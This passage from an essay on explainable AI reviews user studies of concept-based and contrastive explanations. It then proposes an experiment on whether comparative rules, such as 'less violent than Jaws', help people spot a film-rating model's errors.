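| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Adding concepts to the model's answer did not significantly raise overall accuracy in either experiment. People who saw concepts did only slightly better than the 80% they would have scored by always following the model.

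One promising result came from the emails that the model got wrong. On these emails, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. The improvement added less than three points to overall accuracy because only a fifth of the emails were of this kind.

People didn't benefit in the same way on the sparrows. The published averages imply that on birds the model got wrong, people were right about 69% of the time without help, 55% with the model's answer alone and 50% with fixed concepts. These differences weren't statistically significant, but they don't suggest that seeing the concepts made people more alert to errors. Fixed concepts seem to have helped mainly by making people more likely to accept correct answers.

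Letting people edit the concepts may help more. When the model misdetected a concept in a sparrow, participants changed it 33% of the time, compared with only 5% when the detection was correct. But 30 of the 86 people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raised the group's accuracy to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone. The people who chose to edit may have been more careful to begin with, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because excluding the non-editors from the email experiment made no comparable difference.

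*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two earlier experiments. In one, 12 people with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions, and in the other, 104 people played blackjack. Concepts brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Agreement is a doubtful measure of success here because the skin model was right about only about 70% of the images in the experiment. Furby and colleagues also found that people's trust was sometimes misplaced.

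People can also overlook a fault that an explanation reveals. In *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026), 59 participants rated a simulated AI that judged from an image whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Five other images showed what the AI had treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI was apparently using the background, which is irrelevant to the danger. An introductory video had warned participants that too much similarity could be a bad sign.

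On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI at 60.1 when the person's distance from the tracks was the same in all the images and 48.5 when it varied. The ratings were 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, which was not a significant difference. Only five of the 59 participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds. Because they were asked to rate the AI's performance, some may have noticed the repeated background without minding it. With a named direction, readers would at least not have to infer the property from a set of pictures. If the label is right, they can see that a rule classifies films by "vhs" and question it.

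### "Why this rather than that?"

In a 2019 review of philosophy and psychology for AI researchers, Tim Miller argued that people who ask "why?" usually have an alternative in mind, called the foil. Someone who asks why a program called a film horror may want to know why it didn't call the film a comedy, or why it didn't call another film horror. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton as saying that every such question has "an implicit *rather than* built into it". Peter Lipton added that a good answer has to identify a causal difference between the case and its foil, and *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) applies this condition to explanations of AI.

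This seems to favour relative properties, because "scarier than" already states a difference. In the earlier example with six films, the program classified E and F as horror because they were scarier than D. If someone asks why E is a horror film and C isn't, we can say that E is scarier than D and C is less scary, which is short and reports the program's actual rule.

A true comparison can still fail to explain a classification. F is scarier than E, but both are horror films, so the difference does not explain their classification. The foil may also be another category. If scariness counts towards both horror and thrillers, then "it is scarier than D" does not explain why the program chose horror over thriller. The film named in a learned rule is also unlikely to be the one the user had in mind. A program could fix this by asking for the user's foil and reporting only the conditions on which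 the two films differ.

Experiments give the general argument mixed support. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared one-sided explanations with explanations that contrast the AI's choice with another option. As its title states, contrasts that anticipate a person's mistaken choice can improve that person's decision-making skills. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) describes work on self-driving vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but did make people better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

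*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* also warns that people may prefer less effective explanations. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) questions whether contrastive explanations are valuable in every context. None of these experiments compared "scarier than *Alien*" with plain "scary", so the case for relative properties still rests on an analogy.

### A study of comparative rules

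A direct test could use film age ratings, since genre labels such as "horror" are too close to the names of some directions. The program would predict whether a film's British rating is 15 or higher, using one strict rule with at most three comparisons. Participants would see the entire decision procedure, so the study would not depend on whether the explanation was faithful.

If the rule refers to an obscure film, the researchers could substitute a famous one that has the same test films above and below it. This would not change any decision in the study.

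The researchers should also give the program a known weakness. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) removes part of the training data, then tests whether people can identify where the model goes wrong as a result. Here, the researchers could remove most films that received a 15 for strong language but contain little violence. The program would probably learn to rely on violence and rate too many comedies with strong language below 15.

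They would assign participants at random to five groups. The examples are invented.

| Group | Explanation shown with the decision "below 15" |
|---|---|
| Decision only | none |
| Similar films | "similar to *Big* and *Splash*" |
| Plain property | "not very violent" |
| Comparison | "less violent than *Jaws*" |
| Wrong label | "less romantic than *Jaws*", using the violence ranking |

Comparing the third and fourth groups would test whether a relative property helps more than an ordinary one. The last group would show whether the label matters or any fluent comparison has the same effect. The researchers would have to tell that group afterwards that the labels were false.

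Each participant would read summaries of 20 films, including notes on language and violence, and predict each film's rating. They would then see the program's decision with its explanation and give a final answer. The program would be wrong about five of the films. The main score would be the percentage of wrong decisions a participant rejects minus the percentage of correct ones they reject. Someone who rejects four of the five wrong decisions and three of the 15 correct ones would score 80 − 20 = 60 points, and someone who rejects everything would score zero.

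Next, participants would predict the program's decisions on ten new films, without explanations. Five would be foul-mouthed comedies that the program wrongly passes. Someone who knows a lot about age ratings but nothing about the program would get those five wrong, so the task would separate knowledge of the program from knowledge of films. Participants would also choose which of six kinds of film they think the program makes the most mistakes on.

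Participants would rate the explanations last. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) suggests a useful way to combine ratings with accuracy. It counts an explanation as misleading if the user finds it helpful but judges the prediction incorrectly. This measure would also require participants to mark each explanation as helpful or not when they first see it.

A study with about 150 people per group, or 750 in all, would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of wrong decisions that people reject. This sample size accounts for three comparisons, between the comparison group and the decision-only, plain-property and wrong-label groups. It also assumes that individuals' true rejection rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the comparison group liked its explanations best but rejected no more of the wrong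 decisions than the decision-only group, the rules would have failed as a safeguard against errors.
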